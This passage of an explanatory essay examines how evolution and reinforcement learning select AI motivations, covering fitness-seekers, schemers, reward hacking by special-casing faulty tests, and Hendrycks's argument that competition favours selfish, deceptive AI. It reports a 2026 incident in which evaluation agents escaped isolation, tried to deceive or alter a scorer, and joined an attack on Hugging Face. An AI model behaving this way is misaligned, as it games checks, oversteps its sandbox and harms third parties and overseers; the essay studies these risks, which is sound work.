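where h is the history of an agent that learns with r, and the average covers all the environments the agent might be born into.

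The reward that leads to the highest fitness is often not fitness itself. Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead, and its fitness is the number of nuts it cracks. With empty hands, it can pick up a stone or rest. With a stone, it can crack a nut, which uses up the stone, or rest. If its only reward is for cracking nuts, picking up a stone and resting both earn nothing, so it chooses between them at random. It then takes two steps on average to get a stone and one more to crack a nut, which gives 200 nuts in 600 steps. If the agent also gets a small reward for picking up a stone, it always does so at once and cracks 300 nuts in the same number of steps.

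Selection would therefore favour agents that like picking up stones, although the fitness function doesn't count stones. The extra reward helps only because the agent is short-sighted. An agent that looked two steps ahead would crack 300 nuts with either reward. So successful selection can produce a gap between the reward and fitness, because the gap makes up for the learner's limits. The gap becomes harmful if the surroundings change. Where stones are plentiful and crumble when picked up, the agent with the extra reward would keep collecting them.

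The idea first appeared in a shorter paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They tried every reward function in a small set and found a range that beat the obvious reward for the task, even on simple problems. They connect this with animal behaviour. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution probably made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped animals to reproduce. Psychologists once explained such behaviour as a learned association between exploring and food, but children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association. Singh and colleagues think that rewards differ only in how directly they are related to evolutionary success.

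### The Capture the Flag agents

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind evolved rewards on a much larger scale, for agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. The work is old and a poor guide to what current systems can do, but it remains a useful example because the researchers recorded how the rewards changed and what happened without them.

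Two teams of two players try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent takes 4,500 actions in a game before it receives the result. Agents rewarded only with this result learned nothing. So the researchers gave each agent an internal reward, a table that assigned points to each of 13 events, such as picking up the opponents' flag or being tagged by an opponent, which sends a player back to base.

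Reinforcement learning changed each of the 30 agents' networks to earn more of that agent's own points, while population-based training selected among the agents for winning. If past results indicated that one agent would lose to another by a clear margin, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, points table and hyperparameters. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. Each agent played about 450,000 games.

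The evolved rewards changed during training. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on but later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. Agents spent more time defending their own base towards the end, as one would expect from the larger penalty.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the parts of the method by having pairs of identical agents collect flags, with no opponents, on maps the agents had never seen. The table gives the average number of flags per match over 10,000 matches.

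| How the agents trained | Internal reward | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Against copies of themselves | Points set by hand | 9 |
| In a population | Points set by hand | 14 |
| In a population | Evolved points | 23 |
| In a population, with a memory that works at two speeds | Evolved points | 37 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, so evolved points raised the result from 14 to 23. But this does not isolate the effect of selection, because the evolved points also covered all 13 events. The hand-set points, taken from the original game, gave nothing for seven of them, including every event that hurts the agent's team. Fixed random values for all 13 events might also have beaten the game's own points, but the published comparisons do not test this.

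The rewards were also only partly evolved, because the researchers decided in advance which events were good and which were bad. The starting values were random in size but had the correct sign, and a change of 20% can never turn a reward into a penalty. Selection could therefore adjust only the size of each reward or penalty.

With these points, the full agents beat strong human players. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. After 12 hours of practice, two professional games testers won only 25% of their games against a pair of agents.

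It is unclear whether the trained networks represented goals. The researchers could read many facts about the game from a network's internal activity, and one neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. This shows that the network represented the state of the game, but to show that it represented a goal, someone would have to alter such a signal and find that the agent skilfully pursued something else. The points table was part of the training program, so any goal a network had could differ from the points, just as the points differed from winning.

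### The argument from human evolution

Humans are the best-known case of selection producing represented goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues use them to illustrate a risk in AI training. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside the system. Training can be seen as an optimiser, and it may produce a network that is also an optimiser. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and warn that its objective may differ from the one used in training.

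Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they passed on through their own children or through relatives. Humans make plans and pursue goals, but hardly anyone aims to spread their genes. People use contraception, and few men donate sperm. The argument is that if selection for one thing produced minds that want other things, training an AI to do one thing may also produce an AI that wants something else.

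Critics reply that evolution and AI training act on different things. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes this argument about goals as well as the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when the abilities of AI systems suddenly outgrow the methods that keep them safe. It describes human development as two processes, one inside the other. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up a brain with learning rules and a reward system, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. If the brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, for a single step of evolution. Evolution makes no correction during those years when a person starts to learn something that is bad for their fitness.

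The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes a similar reply about the taste for ice cream, a standard example of a human preference that evolution did not directly select for. Genes make ice cream rewarding, and people learn to like it by eating it. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes a network's parameters directly. On this view, a developer who controls what training rewards has far more control over the system's goals than evolution had over ours.

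Pope also objects to describing modern life as a test of minds that evolution trained on the savannah. A person born today starts learning from scratch in the modern world, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to a city. Ancestral and modern people therefore resemble two training runs of the same design on different data. If two such runs produce different behaviour, this does not show that a trained system will change its behaviour in new situations.

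Oly Sourbut defends careful use of the comparison. He says its original purpose was to show that selecting for success at X does not necessarily produce systems that want X. He also points out that some AI training has the layer that the critics say is missing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. It then supplies the rewards that train the main model. Sourbut likens the reward model to the more hard-wired parts of the brain, which shape what the rest of the brain learns.

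### What each premise needs

Sourbut's modest claim needs only one clear example, and humans are one, because evolution selected for fitness and produced minds with other goals. The claim survives the critics' replies, since a genome that works through learning is still part of that process. The stronger claim that AI training usually has this result also requires that training share the features of evolution that produced the mismatch, and a single example can't establish how often a mismatch occurs.

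Pope attributes the mismatch in people to the large gap between the two processes. The Capture the Flag agents also had two levels, but the gap was much smaller. Under the published settings, an agent made about 1,400 learning updates in the 1,000 games that had to pass before its points could change again, compared with Pope's figure of 1.2 billion per human generation. Copies also inherited everything the parent network had learned. The agents' internal reward still differed from winning, so such a difference doesn't require an extreme gap. But the researchers deliberately built in a separate reward because winning was too rare a signal to learn from, so the example gives no evidence that ordinary training creates a second objective by itself.

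The claim that the genome sets only learning rules and rewards is also too simple, because animals are born with some behaviour. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* models evolution as a process that adjusts both a learner's starting parameters and its learning rule. In this model, every failed task during childhood carries a risk of death, so fitness depends on how well a child does at every stage of learning. Suppose two children face three dangers and end up equally skilled. One survives the dangers with probabilities of 90%, 95% and 99%, which gives an 85% chance of reaching adulthood. The other survives them with probabilities of 90%, 92% and 99%, which gives an 82% chance. Selection can raise these chances through faster learning or better inborn behaviour, and the environment determines which it favours. To the extent that evolution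 sets behaviour through the starting parameters, it does what the critics say only gradient descent does.

Pope's point about training runs depends on what counts as the trained system. If it is the adult brain, Pope is right that a modern person's brain developed in the modern world. But if it is the inherited reward system, evolution shaped it in one environment and it now operates in another. Our ancestors' taste for sugar led them to ripe fruit, and the same taste now leads people to soft drinks. A reward model undergoes a similar change of environment when developers train it on one set of answers and then use it to score the new kinds of answer the main model learns to give.

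The critics' strongest argument is that developers have more control than evolution had. Developers can look at what a model is learning, stop the training, change the rewards and start again. They can also add training cases, like the beads in the forager example, in which two possible goals lead to different behaviour.

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters directly, but that doesn't settle which goal the network ends up with. Like selection, gradient descent responds to what a network does on the training examples. If the loss is the squared error and a network already answers every example correctly, the gradient is zero, whatever computation produced the answers. Training would then leave the network unchanged whether it pursued the intended goal or a substitute. It would treat the two cases differently only if the training examples included one for which the two goals lead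 to different answers.

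## What motivations does reinforcement learning select within one model?

Reinforcement learning selects the behaviours that earn a model the most reward on the training tasks. If several motivations lead to the same behaviour on those tasks, the reward cannot favour one over another, and which one the model ends up with depends on what it was like beforehand. Researchers can study this by treating the rival behaviours inside a single network as a population, where each behaviour's share is the probability that the model shows it.

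### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built such a population. They used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google, and multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Each question had a label, A or B. They fine-tuned the model on 1,500 sample answers from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly on label A and refuses on label B, and Bob does the reverse. Every answer starts with the character's name, so it is clear which behaviour is active.

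After this fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, whatever name the model used.

The probability of Alice rose to 1. Accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on label B fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge it needed for B. When the researchers trained on label B instead, Bob took over and accuracy on A fell to zero. Other models gave the same pattern when trained on A:

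| Model | Accuracy on A, before and after | Accuracy on B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

Accuracy on A should double when Alice's share doubles, but in the first row it rose by only 58%. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to the temperature setting. They measured accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest word, so a model that gives Alice a 51% chance on a question answers as Alice every time. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, where the model picks words according to their probabilities, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

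### What came along with the rewarded behaviour

In Sober's terms, there was selection for answering on A and selection of refusing on B. No training question had label B, so training never rewarded refusing on B. That behavior spread because the character who answered on A also refused on B.

In a variant of the experiment, one character reasoned in English and answered on label A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered on label B. Training on B rewarded only the final answer, but it raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A from 40% to 95%. Accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%.

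The effect also occurs without artificial labels. In another variant, Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, and Bob did the reverse. Training on reading comprehension raised reading-comprehension accuracy from 17.2% to 34.3%, while science accuracy fell from 36.5% to zero.

Reinforcement learning could also have raised the reward by teaching Bob to answer on A. But after fine-tuning, Bob almost always refused on A, so training had almost no correct answers from Bob to reinforce. The model produced correct answers from Alice in roughly 30% of attempts, which made switching to Alice much easier to learn than changing Bob.

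### Why the more common behaviour wins a tie

The theorem behind these experiments concerns a mixture of fixed policies trained by ordinary policy gradient. It covers the two effects described earlier, concentration and amplification. In concentration, the mixture loses every policy that gets less reward than the best. In amplification, the most common of several equally good policies increases its lead.

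The proof of amplification is short. Let yᵢ be the logit of policy i, and let vᵢ = exp(−yᵢ), so a policy's weight is proportional to 1/vᵢ. Then

dvᵢ/dt = −(rᵢ − r̄) / Z

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward, r̄ is the average for the whole mixture and Z = Σ exp(yⱼ). Two policies with the same reward have the same right-hand side, so the gap between their values of v never changes. Suppose they start with weights of 20% and 10%, which gives values of 5 and 10. When the first value has fallen to 1, the second is 6, and the ratio of the weights has grown from 2 : 1 to 6 : 1.

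In Barzdukas and colleagues' equations, the rarer policy must eventually disappear, although they leave this question open. The changes in the logits always add up to zero, so as the losing policies' logits fall without limit, the leading policy's logit must rise without limit. The leading policy's v approaches 0 while the rarer policy's approaches 5, and the ratio of their weights grows forever.

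### Twenty policies and calendar years

A second experiment used six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, each of which answered on three labels and refused on the other three. The researchers then trained the model on A, D and F. The policy that answered on exactly those three took over, accuracy on them rose to about 60%, and accuracy on B, C and E fell to zero.

Nine of the twenty policies answer on two of the three rewarded labels, so at first they also earn more reward than average. If every policy is right 60% of the time when it answers, then under the replicator equation the combined share of these nine grows from 45% to about 60% before the winning policy overtakes them. If training stopped at that point, the model would still answer some questions that have unrewarded labels.

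The third experiment labelled each question with a year. Each of three policies answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The fine-tuning data contained these policies in the ratio 80:15:5, and after fine-tuning the model followed the 2024 policy 78% of the time. Training on questions from 2025 made the 2025 policy the most common, at 81%. Further training on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 was zero throughout.

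This is a problem for developers who plan to keep a model reliable by regularly retraining it on recent tasks, because each update fixed the model's behavior for the year it covered but had no effect on its behavior the following year.

The calendar experiment also hints at amplification. On questions from 2025, the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward. The replicator equation would preserve their starting ratio of three to one, so the 2025 policy could not exceed 75%, but it reached 81%. This evidence is weak because the ratio after fine-tuning may have differed slightly from the ratio in the data.

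### Is this selection?

These experiments pass the first of the four checks in a limited sense. The model contains several behaviours, but one set of parameters produces them all. They fail the second check because training changes the probability that the model writes Alice's name but makes no copies of her.

The experiments pass the third check because they identify the trait that matters. Reversing the rewarded label reverses the winner, so Alice wins because she answers on A, not because of her name. They also pass the fourth check, since changing which behaviour earns the reward changes which one wins, both for Alice and Bob and for the calendar policies. A further test could vary the starting shares of two equally rewarded policies and measure how fast the gap between them grows.

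However, the researchers made the mixture themselves. They chose behaviours that came in fixed bundles, and no policy in the mixture answered on every label. The theorem assumes that the bundles stay fixed and that their weights are the same for every question. A model trained on both A and B could instead learn to answer as Alice on A and as Bob on B. Barzdukas and colleagues present their results as proof that such failures can happen, and they found it hard to make the setting realistic in several ways at once. The results do not show how often ordinary models contain such bundles.

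### The behavioural selection model

Alice and Bob are patterns of behaviour, and neither needs a goal. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which extends this reasoning to motivations. Barzdukas and colleagues consider it the clearest discussion of how AI systems generalise at the level of behaviour, and describe their own mechanism as a special case of it.

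The model's units are cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside an AI that influence what it does. A pattern is fit if its actions during training cause it to have influence in deployment, when people use the finished system. To see which patterns are fit, one draws a graph of causes and effects. For a model that writes code, a simple version is a chain:

action → tests pass → high reward → training strengthens the pattern → influence in deployment → long-term results

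A model can be motivated to pursue any link in this chain. Redwood Research studies how to control untrustworthy AI. Its essay *Fitness-Seekers* sorts the fittest motivations into three families.

| Family | What it wants | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed motives ("kludges") | Many specific things, such as passing tests and pleasing the user | Together they happen to produce what training rewards |
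| Fitness-seeker | Reward, influence in deployment, or something very close to them | It aims directly at what decides selection |
| Schemer | A long-term result that influence would help to bring about | It needs to get through training first |

Suppose a coding task includes a faulty test that correct code fails. A model can get full reward only by writing code that treats this test as a special case. An AI will do this if it has a habit of making tests pass, if it wants reward, or if it wants its developer to release it so that it can gain power later. All three motivations earn the same reward, so the covariance between reward and motivation is zero. The same was true of the simulated foragers that ate only red berries.

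The three AIs can behave very differently after training. The first keeps treating tests as special cases, the second looks for whatever now counts as reward, and the third acts on its long-term goal when it gets a good opportunity.

### Kinds of fitness-seeker

Fitness-seekers need not all want the same thing. Redwood Research distinguishes an AI that wants a high reward for the whole episode, one that wants a high return on its current action, and one that wants influence in deployment. An episode is a set of actions that share a reward. The return on an action at time t is the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with later ones counting for less:

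Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode. If γ is 1, every action then has the same return, and the first two kinds of AI behave identically.

These motivations lead to different behaviour when rewards arrive at several points. Suppose an agent writes a program and then a review of it, and receives a separate reward for each. It could raise the program's reward by 3 points by giving up 1 point on the review. An agent that wants reward for the episode would make this trade. But basic policy gradient strengthens the second action only according to the rewards that come after it, so it favours an agent that keeps the point on the review.

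### What decides between equally fit motives

Redwood Research uses the term "implicit priors" for the influences that decide between motives when fitness doesn't. One is simplicity. A fitness-seeker and a schemer each have a single goal that applies to every task, so training strengthens the same pattern each time, whereas mixed motives need a separate adjustment for each kind of task.

A second influence favours fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer has to keep track of why it wants to do well in training, and be ready to stop when doing well no longer serves its goal. Training never uses that readiness, so it might disappear and leave an AI that simply wants to be selected. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because gradient descent does not by itself remove a computation that never affects the output. Something else would have to remove it, such as weight decay, which steadily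 shrinks parameters, or changes that training makes for other reasons.

Developers can also change which motives training selects for. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in the tests. An obedient model then exploits them too, so it gets as much reward as a model that wants reward. Without the instruction, training would favour the model that wants reward over the obedient one.

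The number of goals that fit training is weak evidence about which goal a model will have, unless one also knows how easily training reaches each of them. A well-known argument that schemers are likely relies on such a count. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to do well in training, but only a few goals concern reward itself, so a goal picked at random from all those that fit training would probably belong to a schemer. Training, however, doesn't pick at random. Suppose there are 1,000 schemers' goals and one goal of getting reward, but training is 10,000 times as likely to reach the reward goal as any particular schemer's goal. The chance of a schemer is then 1,000 in 11,000, or about 9%. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same kind of counting would wrongly predict that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, because far more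 networks do that than generalise well.

### Does a trained model want reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* warns against assuming that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not represent reward. For example, reward made Alice take over, although nothing in her sample answers refers to reward.

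The behavioural selection model is compatible with this, because it counts seeking reward as only one of several fit motives. The remaining disagreement is about how likely that motive is. Turner's warning applies most strongly to a network that has no concept of reward and so could hardly start out pursuing it. It applies less to a language model that has read about reinforcement learning and can work out how someone will probably score its answer. Such a model may already reason about scores in some of its attempts, and training can strengthen this reasoning if it leads to higher reward.

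Another objection is that an AI's motives may change as it thinks about them after training, when selection can no longer correct the change. Redwood Research gives two reasons to doubt that fitness-seeking would survive this. An AI that cares only about its current reward has little interest in making its future self care about the same thing, so even a weak long-term goal may prevail. The concept of reward is also hard to apply outside training. For example, it is unclear what an AI that wants reward would do if it fully controlled how rewards are given.

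### Goals that agents carry from one task to the next

Experiments can show which motive emerges when several are equally fit. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to search a maze for an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent that wanted red things would have earned the same reward as one that wanted crosses.

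Researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, and then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects in new mazes, 100 times per pair. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. Giving each object a single score, like a chess rating, predicted which of the two an agent would pick more often in about 90% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores.

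Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, as in earlier work on the same type of network. Each agent's first goal also continued to affect its choices after it had learned a second one. Here the network's design and training history determined the preferences that the reward had left unspecified.

Brown and Young explain the influence of early goals with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, every feature starts at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 2 and crosses a value of 2. If the second goal is a red ring, the agent already values it at 2 because it is red. Training splits the missing 2 points equally between red and rings, which raises red to 3 and rings to 1.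 The agent now chooses a blue cross over a blue ring with a probability of about 73%, although it was last trained to find red rings.

The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It has 57 parameters for 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order mattered less than which goals the agent had trained on.

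The experiments cover one type of network and one kind of task, with a single run of each training sequence. They also cannot test for fitness-seekers or schemers, because a maze agent cannot detect that it is in training.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing much more capable agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

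Many of the agents had accidentally impossible tasks. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. According to METR, submitting these flags would have worked, but the agents believed that the scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive or alter the scorer. An agent that wanted only to hand in the right flag would have submitted it at once. These agents were apparently trying to satisfy the scorer they imagined, which is closer to the fitness-seeker's end of the chain.

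METR had AI agents analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
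| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and to find solutions or records for about 30. A schemer would be expected to have a goal beyond the evaluation. None of the categories is such a goal, although passwords and infrastructure could also serve one.

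Wanting a high score for oneself doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chances of success to run experiments that could help only the others. One ended its run early, with most of its budget unspent, to learn something about the scorer. It thought it was unlikely to succeed anyway because its record already contained a flag it had obtained improperly. It therefore believed it had less to lose, but that doesn't explain why it helped the others. Mixed motives, or a wish for the whole group to score well, would explain this behavior better.

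These counts are rough, because METR did not check the classifications in detail and an agent's written reasoning may leave out its real motives. The incident happened during an evaluation, so the motives came from earlier training, but the counts can't show which part of that training produced them. In a controlled test, researchers could give the same agents impossible tasks but convince half of them that nobody would score the result. If that half lost interest in the scorer's code and stopped attacking other systems, the expectation of a score probably caused the behavior.

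Redwood Research suggests another test, called an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated environment. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. An AI that wants reward now should accept and set its reward to the maximum. A schemer, or an AI that wants influence in deployment, should decline, because accepting would give its developers a reason not to release it. Acceptance would therefore be evidence that the AI wants reward, but refusal could also come from an AI with good motives.

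### Does reinforcement learning create new behaviour?

Reinforcement learning may create new behaviours as well as select among existing ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does so on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

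The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and training raises this to 80% on the first but lowers it to 0.01% on the second. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 2% to 40%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 51%. Training has made the model more reliable by reducing its variation, just as selection reduces variation in a population without new mutations.

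Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set. For 24 of the 25 problems that the original model answered correctly, it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, added new ways of reasoning. They conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested mostly make existing reasoning more likely.

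A behaviour has to appear before training can reinforce it. The training of Alice and Bob generated up to 128,000 answers. A behaviour with a one in a thousand chance of appearing in any given answer would appear about 128 times in that many answers, even if it never became more common. One with a one in a million chance would have only a 12% chance of appearing at all.

But training can reach very rare behaviours in stages. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the solution is one in ten billion. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, that chance rises to 35%. The model could already perform each step some of the time, but the complete solution would have been too rare to observe in practice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes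 the conclusion of Yue and colleagues for training that uses a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning. Most of their tests used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current systems.

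The difference between reweighting behaviours and creating them is also one of degree. With enough attempts, even a program that wrote random words would eventually produce a correct proof, so "already in the model" has to mean that the behaviour appears within a practical number of attempts.

The motivations that reinforcement learning selects may also depend on the starting point. For Alice and Bob, the researchers put both behaviours into the model beforehand, so training only had to make one more likely than the other. The maze agents started with no such behaviours, and their first training stage produced their preferences. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many patterns from human text, including those of people who cheat on tests. If training mostly reweights these patterns, developers could look for worrying motives by sampling the model many times before reinforcement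 learning starts. If training builds new motives in stages, they would have to repeat the search during training.

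## Does selection make AI systems selfish or deceptive?

Selection makes AI systems selfish or deceptive only where selfish or deceptive systems are copied more than others. Whether they are depends on who decides what to copy and on which systems interact with each other. People still decide nearly all of what gets copied in AI, but they can select only on the behaviour they see.

### Hendrycks's argument

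Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will shape future AI systems more than their developers' intentions do. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ in their goals and abilities, new systems resemble the older ones that developers build on, and some spread more widely than others.
2. Competition between companies and between countries decides which systems spread, because anyone who refuses to use the most effective ones loses ground to rivals who do.
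3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, which AI development is unlikely to provide.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic ones, but less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent has every option the first has, plus some others, so it will tend to earn more. An agent that is deeply involved in a company's daily work is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in use. Selection can also favor deception. People who rate an AI's answers reward what they believe to be true, so an AI with more accurate information than its raters can score well by telling them what they expect to hear.

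By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Lions that kill cubs fathered by their rivals are selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over someone's job often is too. This broad definition makes the third step easier to accept but weakens the conclusion, because it also covers a helpful program that replaces a worse one. The conclusion is alarming only if the traits that spread include deception and the pursuit of power, and Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits spread.

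### Domestication is also selection

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding.

On this view, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many biologists consider house cats only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. An AI system would "go feral" if it began to copy itself without human supervision. At present, people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw, and they have reason to remove any that seem selfish or deceitful.

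Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". In their view, he shows that AI systems will undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, which includes breeding, but his prediction that they will be selfish depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants survive. They also place AI development far from the paradigm cases in Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian space, because engineers can foresee some effects of a change, redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors.

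They acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Safety therefore depends on which traits the breeders want and whether they can select for those traits under market pressure.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules people could inspect. Modern neural networks perform better but are much harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear energy became safer while companies and states competed. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines, regulators set standards, and courts make companies pay for accidents. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque.

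AI also differs from aviation in who bears the harm. A passenger who picks a careless airline shares the danger, but a company whose agent lies to other people may profit while those people are harmed. The company, as the customer, would then have no reason to select against the lying. The agent Hendrycks describes, which avoids getting caught, is a domesticated agent whose owner likes the result. This supports his prediction that competition can favour such agents, although that can happen without blind selection.

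### Selfishness depends on who meets whom

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defectors eliminated cooperators. That result depends on the assumption that individuals meet at random, so it doesn't prove that selection favours selfishness in general.

Suppose instead that an individual meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

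cooperator: 3r + 3(1 − r)x

defector: 1 + 4(1 − r)x

The cooperator's lead over the defector is therefore

3r − 1 − (1 − r)x

When cooperators are very rare, x is close to 0, and they gain share if r is greater than 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates, x is close to 1 and the lead is 4r − 2, so cooperators gain at every share only if r is greater than 1/2. If r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the population settles at a mixture.

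| r | Cooperators' lead when rare | Cooperators' lead when common | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | Defectors take over |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | Defectors take over |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | A stable mixture with 33% cooperators |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Cooperators take over |

The rows use the same payoffs and replicator equation and differ only in who meets whom, so selection alone does not determine whether cooperation survives.

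Repeated meetings can also protect cooperation. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of leading to another with the same partner, which gives ten rounds on average. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move. Two such players earn 30 each, and two players who always defect earn 10 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player earns 9. With random matching, tit-for-tat spreads once more than about 6% of the population uses it, but it dies out below that share.

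These results are only partly reassuring about AI. If an agent deals mostly with copies of itself, r is high and selection favours cooperation among the copies, but they could still work together against people. Deception can also undermine the conditions that allow cooperation to evolve, because defectors that can pass as cooperators stop cooperators from reliably finding one another, which lowers r.

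### Breeder and ecosystem selection

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. Such systems would need to make copies that inherit differences, some of which would have to affect how many further copies they make.

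The paper separates two kinds of selection. In breeder scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, fitness depends on what happens to spread in an open environment, and human control weakens. The distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral populations. Müller and colleagues say that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

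This does not require human-level intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals despite being far simpler than they are. AI could also evolve faster than organisms do, because it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from other species. A language model might similarly work out what it needs in order to replicate, then find code that provides it.

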